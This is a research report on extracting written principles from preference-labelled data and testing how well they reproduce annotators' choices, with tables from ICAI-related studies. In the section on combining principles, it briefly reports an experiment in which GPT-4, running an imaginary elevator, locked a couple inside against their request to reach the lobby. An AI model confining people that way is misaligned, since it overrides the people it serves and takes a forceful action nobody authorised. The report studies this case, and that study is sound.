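Omitting a feature may distort the other weights without any visible sign. The 23 features in the sycophancy study don't include word count, so any preference for longer responses would be spread over traits like "informative" and "rigorous". Sharma and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were by dropping features they had measured and checking how the remaining weights changed. The weights moved somewhat but kept the same general pattern. This check is sensible, but it only shows the effect of omitting features like the measured ones, and an unmeasured feature with a stronger influence could still change the results.

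### Separate scores or a joint regression?

Separate scores are a good starting point for a developer who wants to know what a reward model might learn from the data. If lists win 60% of the time, a model trained on those labels may learn to produce lists, even if annotators were responding to length. Separate scores are also safer with few labels, and adding another trait doesn't change the existing scores, which makes datasets easier to compare.

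Joint regression is better for deciding between rival explanations, such as lists and length, and for choosing a short set of principles that don't repeat each other. It needs more data and well-measured features, and its weights can be interpreted only alongside the list of features in the regression. Movva and colleagues test each feature separately with length as a control, which is a reasonable compromise because length is easy to measure and related to many other traits. This won't separate traits such as friendliness and enthusiasm, which overlap for reasons other than length. When a trait has a high separate score but a joint weight near zero, it helps to read the pairs in which it occurs without the features that usually accompany it.

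## Testing whether the principles reproduce the original choices

A weight or a strength score describes one principle. To test a whole constitution, researchers measure its reconstruction accuracy, ideally on new pairs.

Researchers first split the preference pairs at random into training pairs and test pairs. They run the entire extraction on the training pairs only. An AI judge then reads the constitution and the two responses in each test pair, and picks one of the responses.

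The judge's prompt affects what this number measures. Findeis and colleagues instruct the judge to follow the rules where they apply and to choose at random where they don't. But they expect it to fill gaps in the rules with its own knowledge of what people like, so some of its correct picks may not depend on the constitution. AI judges can also favour a response because of its position, so *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) shows each pair in both orders and averages the two scores.

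### What to compare the score with

Random guessing matches 50% of the original choices on average, but with 65 pairs its score will fall between about 38% and 62% in 19 tests out of 20.

Comparison with a default judge is a more demanding test, but it is fair only if the rest of the prompt stays the same. *PReMISE* (2026) uses one judge prompt for every method it compares and changes only the list of criteria. In Findeis and colleagues' experiments, the default GPT-4o judge had a different prompt, about ranking models for a leaderboard, so the constitution is not the only reason their scores differ.

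Henneking and Beger kept the prompt and replaced the constitution with an irrelevant one, about preferring cats to dogs and the like. They ran the original ICAI algorithm on three kinds of data:

| Test pairs | Extracted constitution | Irrelevant constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF replies that GPT-4o rewrote to follow known principles | 92.0% | 62.5% |
| Pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with quality ratings, where the ratings clearly differ | 71.2% | 47.0% |
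| Ordinary HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs | 60.7% | 56.6% |

On the ordinary pairs, the right constitution beat the irrelevant one by only four points, which could be due to chance with 500 test pairs. Two revised versions of the algorithm did no better on these pairs.

A trained reward model's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how well the labels can be predicted from the text. If the reward model scores 80% and the constitution scores 65%, the constitution is missing something that matters. If both score 65%, the labels may be too inconsistent to predict better, or the reward model may have had too few training examples.

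Agreement among annotators helps to separate those two explanations, although a constitution can match annotators more often than they match each other. For example, if each annotator independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time, two annotators will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), but a constitution that always picks the more popular response will match any one annotator 80% of the time. This is one way a reward model could reach about 72% on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, even though Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of their sample.

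### Data with known rules

Findeis and colleagues began with their three artificial datasets, each with 30 pairs and three known rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the constitutions and applied them. The researchers also tested PairRM, a reward model with 400 million parameters, both as published and after fine-tuning on the same 30 pairs.

| | Cats, colours, ice cream | Truthful, helpful, polite | The same, reversed |
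| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with constitution | 87% | 92% | 84% |
| Default judge | 38% | 100% | 0% |
| PairRM | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| PairRM, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The constitution raised the judge's agreement with the reversed labels from 0% to 84%. On labels that always matched the judge's own preferences, it lowered agreement from 100% to 92%.

These scores don't measure how well the rules would work on new pairs, because the researchers used the same 30 pairs for extraction and testing. The best constitution for the reversed labels includes the rule "Select the response that provides incorrect details about the US capital", which helps with a pair or two in this dataset but would be useless almost anywhere else. The fine-tuned PairRM could have memorised the labels, and Findeis and colleagues say its scores probably overestimate its performance on unseen data.

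PairRM scored 73% on the first dataset without having seen the rules, but that score and the default judge's 38% could easily have arisen by chance. The ten pairs about cats and dogs are not independent tests, since a model that happens to favour cats will get most of them right. The dataset is therefore closer to three independent tests than to thirty.

Findeis and colleagues state the colour rule as preferring green over blue, but the best constitution for that dataset has two principles that favour blue. The best run reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, which would hardly be possible if the judge followed those principles and the labels favoured green. The paper probably states the rule the wrong way round.

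### AlpacaEval, with the labels as they were and flipped

To test the method on real choices, Findeis and colleagues took 65 training pairs and 65 test pairs from AlpacaEval. They labeled each pair by the majority vote of the four annotators, breaking ties at random. They then repeated the experiment with every label flipped, so the algorithm had to find rules for choosing the response people had rejected. GPT-4o wrote all the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo applied them. A larger version of the flipped test used all 648 pairs, half of them for testing. The figures for the language models are averages over six runs.

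| | Original labels | Flipped labels | Flipped labels, 324 test pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with constitution | 68.5% | 66.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o, default | 72.6% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, default with its picks reversed | 28.0% | 72.3% | – |
| GPT-4o, PopAlign | 69.1% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with constitution | 67.4% | 39.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, default | 64.9% | 35.9% | 45.8% |
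| PairRM | 64.6% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| PairRM, fine-tuned | 69.2% | 38.5% | 50.0% |

The constitution's 68.5% score on the original labels is almost useless for evaluating it, because a judge that ignored the rules would have scored about 73%. Findeis and colleagues expected this and aimed only to match the default judge while gaining a list of rules that people can read and edit.

A much newer experiment suggests that the judge may hardly need the principles on ordinary labels. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 extract 30 principles from 520 AlpacaEval pairs. On those pairs, the principles were right 88% of the time on average, but a typical one applied to only about two pairs. On 128 new pairs, their average accuracy fell to 59%, and at least half applied to one pair or none. The judge's accuracy was nearly the same on both sets, at 67.3% on the original pairs and 68.0% on the new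 ones, probably because it was mostly following its own preferences.

Flipping the labels removes that help, because the judge's default choices are then wrong most of the time. With a constitution, GPT-4o's accuracy on the flipped labels rose from 26.9% to 66.4%, and from 33.8% to 61.5% in the larger test.

Some of that gain may not come from the principles' content. An instruction to follow the given rules, and to choose at random if none applies, could by itself stop the judge from applying its default preferences and raise its score to about 50%. Henneking and Beger's irrelevant constitution seems to have had this effect on the UltraFeedback pairs, where the judge scored 47% even though one response in each pair had a much higher rating. The gain over 50% is therefore a safer measure of what the principles contributed. It is 16 points in the small test and 11 in the large one.

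GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same constitutions but largely failed to follow them. Findeis and colleagues write that it did no better than random choice, but it scored 39.5% in the small test, well below random, and slightly above random in the larger one. The same constitution can therefore score well or badly depending on the model that applies it. How the principles are combined also affects the result.

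The table shows a weakness in the flipped test. Reversing the default judge's picks scores 72.3%, higher than the constitution's 66.4%. Many of the extracted principles describe bad answers, with phrases such as "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" and "lacks detailed achievements". Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles like these could put the model into an "opposite persona" that rejects the answers it would normally choose. In that case, the judge has learned only that the worse answer wins in this dataset, and the details of the principles may hardly matter.

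The flipped test is good evidence that a constitution can override the judge's default preferences, but much weaker evidence that it captures what annotators care about. The dataset about cats, colours and ice cream gives better evidence of that, since the constitution's 87% is well above both the default judge (38%) and its reverse (62%). A stronger test would use real annotators whose preferences neither a default judge nor its reverse predicts well, with enough pairs to keep some for testing. The individual Chatbot Arena users Findeis and colleagues studied had too few labels for that.

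### The reward model and PopAlign

PopAlign, which writes its principles without using any labels, performed about the same as the default judge on both versions of the data. The constitution therefore succeeded on flipped labels because its principles came from those labels, not just because they were written down before the judge chose.

Fine-tuned PairRM is the fairer rival, because it learned from the same training pairs as the constitution. On the original labels it did about as well. On the flipped ones, it improved by only three points in the small test and reached 50% in the larger one. (A second table in the paper gives it 46.6% in the small test, but that isn't a whole number of pairs out of 65, so it probably belongs to the larger test.)

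Constitutions have an advantage when labels are scarce, because a sentence can reverse a language model's choices at once, whereas a few dozen examples barely shift a reward model whose earlier training favors the opposite choices. But PairRM, the reward model tested, is small, and the researchers fine-tuned it on only 55 pairs, after setting aside ten to decide when to stop training.

### Passing a constitution to another model

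If a constitution works only for the model that wrote it, its principles may depend on an interpretation that other readers wouldn't share. Findeis and colleagues gave the constitution that had done best on the flipped training pairs to two Anthropic models.

| Judge | Default | With GPT-4o's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2% | 58.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9% | 59.7% |

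The paper concludes that the constitution transfers well, with some loss. Both Claude models clearly stopped following their own preferences, but random guessing would match or beat the 59% score on 65 pairs about one time in ten. The result could mean that other models understand the constitution, or that it mostly led them to set aside their own preferences.

Later evidence suggests that models read the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues had six models apply the same ICAI principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on a repeat run 81% of the time, so much, but not all, of the disagreement is random.

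### How much do the principles compress?

Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a compressed version of the preference data. The calculation below, which is this report's own, uses information theory to check how much the constitution compresses the data.

If each response is equally likely to win, a label carries one bit of information. A judge that is right with probability $p$ leaves some uncertainty about the label, given by the entropy

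$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.66$, the entropy is about 0.925 bits. The constitution and its judge have removed 0.075 bits, or 7.5% of the uncertainty in each label. Other accuracies work out as follows:

| Accuracy | Uncertainty removed per label |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% |
| 61.5% | 3.9% |
| 66% | 7.5% |
| 72.3% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 53.1% |

Accuracy makes a constitution look better than this because random guessing would already match about half of the labels. The fourth row shows the default GPT-4o judge with its picks reversed. These reversed picks remove about twice as much uncertainty as the constitution does.

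The calculation assumes that each of the judge's picks is 66% likely to be right. If the principles instead settled 32% of the pairs with certainty and the judge guessed at random on the rest, accuracy would still be 66%. But the principles would have removed 32% of the uncertainty, provided we knew which pairs they had settled. The true figure lies between 7.5% and 32%, and we can't tell where if the judge returns only its pick.

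The constitution also takes up space. The best one for the flipped AlpacaEval labels is 182 characters long, leaving out the repeated opening words. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so the constitution takes about 180 bits, while its 7.5% saving on 65 labels is only about 5 bits. At that rate, it would start to save space overall after about 2,400 labels. These constitutions are better described as summaries than as compression, since they lose most of the information about individual choices.

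### Checking a reported accuracy

These checks cover most of what can make a reconstruction accuracy misleading:

- Find out whether the test pairs played any part in the extraction. *CDRRM* (2026) keeps a set of rules if a model using them reproduces the label of the pair they came from. That is a reasonable filter, but "select the response that names Cyril Ramaphosa" would pass it. In Clifford and colleagues' experiments, the AI judge's average accuracy fell from 66.4% on training pairs to 64.5% on test pairs, and a simple majority vote of the principles fell from 69.5% to 60.7%.

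- Look for a default judge or an irrelevant constitution, ideally with the same prompt. Clifford and colleagues report neither. Their GPT-4o judge scored 64.1% on AlpacaEval with 30 principles, below the 72.6% that Findeis and colleagues' default judge reached on a different sample, so those principles may have added nothing.

- Check how many runs there were and what changed between them. GPT-4o's 66.4% on flipped labels is an average of runs that ranged from 54% to 72%. In the transfer experiment, all four runs used one constitution, so their close agreement can't show whether another constitution would transfer as well.

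- Count the test pairs. An accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of about 12 points with 65 pairs and 3 points with 1,000. More runs don't help if they reuse the same pairs. Findeis and colleagues describe drawing new pairs for each run, but the default GPT-4o judge's scores had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, when new samples of 65 would normally give about 5. The runs probably shared one test set.

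- Check that the judge answered every pair. Claude 3 Haiku scored 59.65% in all four runs, which is impossible with 65 answers but is exactly 34 out of 57.

- Note how old the models are. Findeis and colleagues' main results come from models released in 2024. On ordinary labels, newer ones have made only a small difference: when one model filled every role, Clifford and colleagues' average across three datasets was 63.9% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. They didn't flip the labels, though, and that is where GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o differed most, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure is a poor guide to how current models would do.

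## Combining principles into one decision

In Findeis and colleagues' definition, a language model applies the whole constitution at once. A list of principles rarely specifies which one takes priority or what to do when none fits, so whoever applies the list has to supply those rules. Different rules can produce different choices from the same votes.

### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose three principles apply to a pair of responses. "Select the factually correct response" matches the annotators' choices 70% of the time, and it favours response A. "Select the response with a numbered list" (60%) and "select the longer response" (58%) both favour B. A majority vote picks B. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, picks A.

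Another option is to weight each vote by its log-odds, which depend on the principle's accuracy $p$:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Response A then gets 0.85 and response B gets 0.41 + 0.32 = 0.73, so A wins narrowly. The difference corresponds to a 53% chance that the annotator preferred A. B would win if the length rule were right 62% of the time instead of 58%, and that 4-point change is within the margin of error for an accuracy measured on 100 pairs, which is about 10 points.

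Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit this weighting to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes when the voters' accuracies are known, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the voters' mistakes are independent. Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and it probably fails here because lists tend to make responses longer. If the list rule and the length rule always agreed, they would amount to one vote, and B's total would fall to about 0.41.

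A joint regression can allow for this overlap, whereas simpler rules score each principle only on how it performs alone. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) makes this point about Tallying and Take The Best, two rules from psychology that are essentially majority vote and priority vote. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses both rules, along with a weighted sum, as baseline theories of how people choose between two options. Choosing a formula to combine a constitution's principles therefore also involves guessing how the annotators weighed their reasons.

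Log-odds weights are unreliable when a principle has few votes. The rule about declining to help with a crime, which was right all 12 times in the earlier example, would get an infinite weight, but so would a rule that was right the only time it applied. A common Bayesian remedy is to add one imaginary correct vote and one imaginary incorrect vote to every record. The weights become 2.56 for the 12–0 record and 0.69 for the 1–0 record, which seems about right.

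### Principles that shouldn't be outvoted

In a weighted sum, several minor strengths can make up for a serious failure. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, scored answers to medical and scientific questions against checklists written for each question. In one version, an essential criterion counted for 1.0, an important one for 0.7 and an optional one for 0.3. An answer that missed an essential criterion could therefore make up the full 1.0 by meeting one important criterion and one optional one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this "compensation" and describes an alternative that groups several criteria and counts them only if the response meets all of them.

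Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the whole checklist to an AI judge, which returned a single score. Models trained on those scores did best overall, while the fixed weights gave more control but could be brittle. The researchers had set the weights by hand, so better weights might have narrowed the gap.

Legal systems often resolve conflicts between rules by ranking them, as when US federal law overrides state law. But a ranking can leave open how a rule applies to a particular case. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-4 operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put protecting humans above obeying them. After a passenger said the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. The ranking put the couple's safety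 above their request to go to the lobby, but it didn't settle whether confining them was itself a harm.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that AI constitutions need meta-principles, which are rules for balancing the other rules. An inferred constitution is unlikely to contain any, because the proposer usually explains why one response beat another, and a rule such as "accuracy matters more than brevity except in casual conversation" is hard to infer from a single pair.

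### Five executors, one list of principles

An AI judge that reads a constitution has to balance the principles, and it is hard to infer from its choices how it does so. One check is to have the judge score each criterion separately and measure how well those scores predict its overall verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B, after allowing for interactions between criteria. No simple weighting of the criteria could therefore reproduce DeepSeek's verdicts.

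Clifford and colleagues measured how much the choice of executor matters for inferred constitutions. They used AlpacaEval, with 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs, and Chatbot Arena and PRISM, each with 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs. They ran the whole procedure on each dataset with each of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. That made 18 set-ups, each with a constitution of 30 principles.

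Five executors then applied the same constitution. One was an AI judge that read the principles and picked a response. The other four used the scoring model's votes: a majority vote, a priority vote, a decision tree, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. The table gives average results on the test pairs, in percent. ICAI+ adds a refinement step, described below.

| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI+ |
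| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With plain ICAI principles, the AI judge and the majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the judge's 3.8-point lead means it was right in about 57% of them. The lead looks real, since the judge did at least as well as the majority vote in all 18 set-ups, even though Clifford and colleagues had selected the principles to suit a majority vote.

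The reason for the judge's lead is less clear. The judge might weigh the principles better than a vote can, or it might ignore them and use its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues think some of its accuracy comes from those preferences, and their prompt allows this by asking which response is "better overall". A comparison with a default judge would have helped separate the two explanations. The judge may also have had more information. Its prompt template includes the user's request, while the template for voting on principles has fields only for the two responses. Unless the request was included with the responses, the scoring model had to decide which answer was "more relevant" without seeing the question.

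The choice among formulas had less effect on accuracy. Apart from the single tree, the formulas were within about a percentage point of each other in accuracy on plain principles. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found similarly small differences among four ways of weighting and grouping the same criteria. Accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge model and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. But formulas with similar accuracy can produce different decisions. In Clifford and colleagues' data, the majority vote and the priority vote differed by less than a point in accuracy, yet they disagreed on about one pair in six.

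### Why a small decision tree can't count votes

A decision tree tests one principle at a time and follows a different branch for each result. This suits a priority vote, because the tree can check the most accurate principle first, stop if it applies, and otherwise move on to the next. Each principle adds two endpoints, or leaves, one for A and one for B, and a final leaf covers pairs to which no principle applies. Thirty principles therefore need only 61 leaves.

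Counting is much harder to represent because a tree can't keep a running total, so it needs separate branches for different ways of reaching the same count. With three principles, a tree can stop after two if they agree but must check the third if they don't, which takes six leaves. With five principles, a tree built this way needs 20 leaves.

Clifford and colleagues prove that the problem grows exponentially. If $d$ is an odd number of principles that always vote, any tree that reproduces their majority exactly needs at least

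$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

leaves. The reason is that a leaf can safely return A only if more than half of the principles on the path to it voted for A. Otherwise, all the remaining ones could vote for B and reverse the result. Each leaf therefore covers only a small share of the possible combinations, and the tree needs a great many leaves to cover them all. For 29 principles, the minimum is 16,384, and the largest training sets had 800 pairs.

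Small trees should therefore resemble priority votes, and they did. With ICAI+ principles, the tree agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs and had almost the same accuracy. But with plain principles, it scored two points below the priority vote, so its inability to count can't be the whole explanation. Its accuracy fell from 63.2% on the training pairs to 58.0% on the test pairs, which suggests that it also learned accidental patterns. LightGBM can approximate a count by adding many small trees, and it did about as well as the majority vote.

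### Refining the principles with ICAI+

ICAI+ changes only how Clifford and colleagues find the candidate principles, in two ways.

The first change is to test each candidate principle early, on up to 100 training pairs, and drop bad ones before they use up many votes. With most of the models, ICAI+ drops a principle if it applies to less than 2% of the pairs after 50 have been checked, or if its accuracy is below 55% once it has more than four votes.

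The second change is to rewrite mediocre principles, typically those with accuracy between 55% and 65%, using examples of where they succeed and fail. The proposer often adds an exception, and the new version goes through the same tests. This continues until 50 principles have passed, and then the selection step picks 30.

A principle might favour concrete details about a product's features unless the user asked for something brief. This exception is a small meta-principle, because it specifies when brevity takes priority over detail. Other exceptions are as vague as the rules they qualify. One principle favours complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", which leaves the model to decide how much detail is excessive.

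Rewriting the principles seems to help beyond filtering them. Clifford and colleagues compared majority votes of ten rewritten principles with majority votes of ten that had passed the filter unchanged, and the rewritten principles were significantly more accurate.

The new principles also cover more of the test pairs, about 50% on average over the 18 set-ups, up from about 17%. Their average accuracy rose only from about 60% to 62%. A typical pair therefore got about 15 votes instead of five. If 15 principles were each right 62% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 83% of the time. The majority was actually right 64.6% of the time, hardly better than one average principle, so the principles must make many of the same mistakes.

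### Which of the gains are real?

The paper gives 95% intervals based on the variation across the 18 set-ups. The AI judge's one-point gain, from 64.5% to 65.5%, is well within them. The intervals for the majority vote barely overlap, at 58.8% to 62.6% before refinement and 62.0% to 67.2% after it. Agreement between the two executors rose by five points, but its intervals overlap more (69.2% to 77.6% and 74.3% to 82.5%), so that gain is less certain.

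ICAI and ICAI+ ran on the same datasets with the same models, so comparing them within each set-up is a better test than checking for overlap, which is too strict. In the paper's detailed results, the majority vote improved in 16 of the 18 set-ups, with an average gain of 3.9 points and a 95% interval of about 2 to 6. The AI judge improved in 12, and the interval for its average gain runs from slightly below zero to about 2. These intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because the six models share the same test pairs, but the majority vote's gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

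After refinement, the judge's lead fell to 0.9 points, all of which came from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model. For the other five models, both executors averaged about 66%. (The abstract gives 66% for transparent executors and 67% for AI judges, but the table above shows the averages over all 18 set-ups.) The two executors still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs, and the judge was right in only about 52% of those disputes. Switching from one to the other would therefore change many labels without making the whole set noticeably more accurate.

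On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote became less accurate once a constitution had more than 20 to 30 principles, because weak principles began to outvote good ones. Choosing principles for how well they vote together, instead of ranking them by net votes, raised the majority vote's accuracy on training pairs from 66.8% to 70.5%, but lowered it slightly on test pairs, from 62.7% to 61.5%.

### When models read a principle differently

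A fixed formula can give different results if a different model supplies the votes. Clifford and colleagues' comparison of six models used ten principles from each model's constitutions and covered both plain and refined principles.

| Principles | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on which response it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICAI, two different models | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| ICAI+, two different models | 80.9% | 73.0% |
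| One model, repeated run | 87.0% | 80.5% |

The last column counts only the votes where both models, or both runs, marked the principle as relevant. The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for plain ICAI principles, but its tables give 72.2% for those and 73.0% for ICAI+.

Random votes would agree half the time, so 72% is not very high, but 80.5% is also low for a model repeating its own work. Clifford and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, which makes output as repeatable as possible. Many of the votes are probably close calls that small differences in processing can change.

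The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average agreement. Without it, the average for plain principles is about 75%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of votes on these principles, about as often as a model agrees with itself, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano agreed on only 65.4%. Capable models therefore seem to interpret most principles similarly, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to pass a constitution from one to another.

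ICAI+ made almost no difference to this agreement, perhaps because it rewrites principles to match the labels without checking whether other models would understand them. He and colleagues instead rewrote rules to reduce disagreement among a panel of models. The new rules made the models' judgments significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. Telling the models how to interpret the rules also helped. Inferred principles could be rewritten in the same way, although a rule that every model interprets the same way might still predict the annotators' choices poorly.

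Agreement between models also doesn't mean that they read a principle as the annotators would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper models built for such decisions and finds both "wrong in the same places". Having people apply a sample of the principles is a better check than adding another model.

### Choosing an executor

For an audit, a majority vote or a weighted sum is usually the better choice, because anyone can trace a decision back to the votes that produced it. With refined principles, these methods lose little or no accuracy. It also helps to run an AI judge and read the pairs on which it disagrees with the vote or sum. Some disagreements will arise because the constitution is missing a consideration, and others because the scoring model has misread a principle.

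Rare but serious principles need separate treatment. If a rule about refusing to help with crimes applies to 6% of pairs, more common rules about lists and length can easily outvote it. A priority vote prevents this, but it needs a minimum number of votes or a Bayesian adjustment. Otherwise, principles that were right once or twice by luck will rank highest. An auditor can also report a rare but serious rule separately and leave it out of the vote.

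An AI judge is simpler for predicting new labels because it needs only one prompt per pair, whereas a majority vote needs a verdict on each of 30 principles, even if several fit into one prompt. The judge was also more accurate with the original ICAI principles, but it should first beat a default judge. If the annotators' preferences run against the model's own, a formula may be safer, though Clifford and colleagues didn't test this. The scoring model would then only have to identify the more concise response, for example, without having to prefer it.

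Whichever executor researchers use, they should publish its prompt or formula with the constitution and name the models that proposed and scored the principles. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) show why in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, where they had ten models judge whether answers to questions were accurate. More detailed prompts made the judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the model shifted leniency by as much as 56.1 points, although overall accuracy rarely changed much. The most useful number to add is how often the chosen executor agrees with a plain majority vote on the same test pairs. If they rarely agree, many of the choices depend on rules that the constitution doesn't contain.

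## Whether recovered principles are the annotators' reasons

A constitution can reproduce most of an annotator's choices and still be wrong about the reasons for them, because different sets of principles may fit the same choices equally well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. More data would resolve only some cases of it.

### Longer or more detailed?

Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs of responses. In 90 of them, the longer response is also the more detailed one, and annotators pick it 72 times. In the other 10, one response is longer and the other is more detailed, and annotators pick the more detailed one 7 times. "Select the more detailed response" therefore matches 79 of the 100 labels, and "select the longer response" matches 75. Either rule would be a reasonable principle, and the two would pick the same response in nine out of ten new pairs.

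Only the 10 pairs on which the rules disagree can distinguish between them. In the other 90, the response both rules favour won 80% of the time. If only detail mattered, the more detailed response should win about 8 of the 10. If only length mattered, it should win about 2, and if both mattered equally, they would cancel out and it should win about 5.

| What annotators respond to | Expected wins for the more detailed response | Chance of 7 or more wins |
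| --- | --- | --- |
| Only detail | 8 of 10 | 88% |
| Both equally | 5 of 10 | 17% |
| Only length | 2 of 10 | 0.1% |

So the data count heavily against a pure length rule, although the small gap between 79% and 75% doesn't make this obvious. They can't rule out that length matters as much as detail, since a fair coin gives 7 or more heads in 10 tosses about 17% of the time. If the more detailed response kept winning 70% of the time, having 30 pairs where detail and length favor different responses would reduce that probability to about 2%. At the present rate, finding those 30 would take 300 pairs in total.

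Even then, an unmeasured trait could explain the result. A response that is longer than its rival but less detailed probably repeats itself. Annotators who like length and dislike repetition would usually pick the more detailed response in those pairs, even if they didn't care about detail.

### What comparisons can identify

Most of the regressions in earlier sections assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a score and the gap between two scores sets the odds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption. With unlimited data, they point out, what the labels determine is how often one response beats another on a given prompt, for the pairs that appear in the data. Scores that explain those win rates exist only if the odds can be written as a ratio:

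$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

Here $h$ assigns a positive number to each response to the prompt. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A has to beat C by four to one. If annotators split evenly between A and C, no values of $h$ fit all three ratios.

Training still returns scores in that case. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the win rates these scores predict are the closest possible to the real ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by 6.6 percentage points on average when the model's assumption failed, compared with 2.8 when it held. A written principle's weight therefore partly reflects the mix of pairs, and the same annotators could produce a different weight if they judged a different mix.

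Even when scores exist, the data may hardly constrain some of them. The paper measures this with a quantity called connectivity, and its bound on the error grows as connectivity shrinks. When the score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity comes down to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is the amount of variation in the direction in which the pairs vary least. In the length-or-detail example, with each feature coded as 1 or −1, the matrix is

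$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The large one belongs to the sum of the two weights, which the data pin down well. The small one belongs to the difference between them, which is what anyone choosing between the rules wants to know. It is always twice the share of pairs on which the two features disagree, so if they never disagreed it would be zero, and a million pairs would be no better than a hundred.

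Connectivity seems to matter on real data too. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, a collection of Reddit comments, was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on HH-RLHF, although the SHP model's scores separated the responses less widely. SHP's connectivity to the test pairs was more than four times that of HH-RLHF. This result fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern.

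How developers construct the pairs also affects how strong a preference looks. Developers often generate $N$ responses and pair the best with a weaker one. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the same three researchers derive what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest version, the rejected response is an independent random draw. If $F$ is the share of responses that a given response equals or beats, its learned score is then roughly $(N-1)\ln F$ plus a constant. With $N = 2$, the scores of responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles differ by 0.59, which gives the better one a 64% chance of being preferred. With $N = 8$, the difference is 4.1 and the chance is 98%. The judge ranks the responses identically in both cases, so a large weight does not necessarily mean that a reason was important to the judge.

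Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data on tasks that unfold in steps, as a conversation does. Suppose a clarifying question earns two points under one rule, but those points are subtracted on the next turn. A second rule is the same except that it ignores clarifying questions. If later turns are not discounted, both rules give every complete conversation the same total, so annotators' comparisons of complete conversations can't tell the rules apart, though comparisons of shorter stretches could. A principle about what a chatbot should do at one point in a conversation therefore needs labels for that point.

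They also show that annotators who make mistakes can reveal more than annotators who never do. If mistakes are more likely when two options are close, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, the error rate shows how much better one option is, whereas perfect annotators would reveal only the order. But estimating this requires many labels per pair and errors that follow the formula. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so they give weaker evidence about how much a principle matters than about whether it counts for or against a response.

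### Many annotators, one constitution

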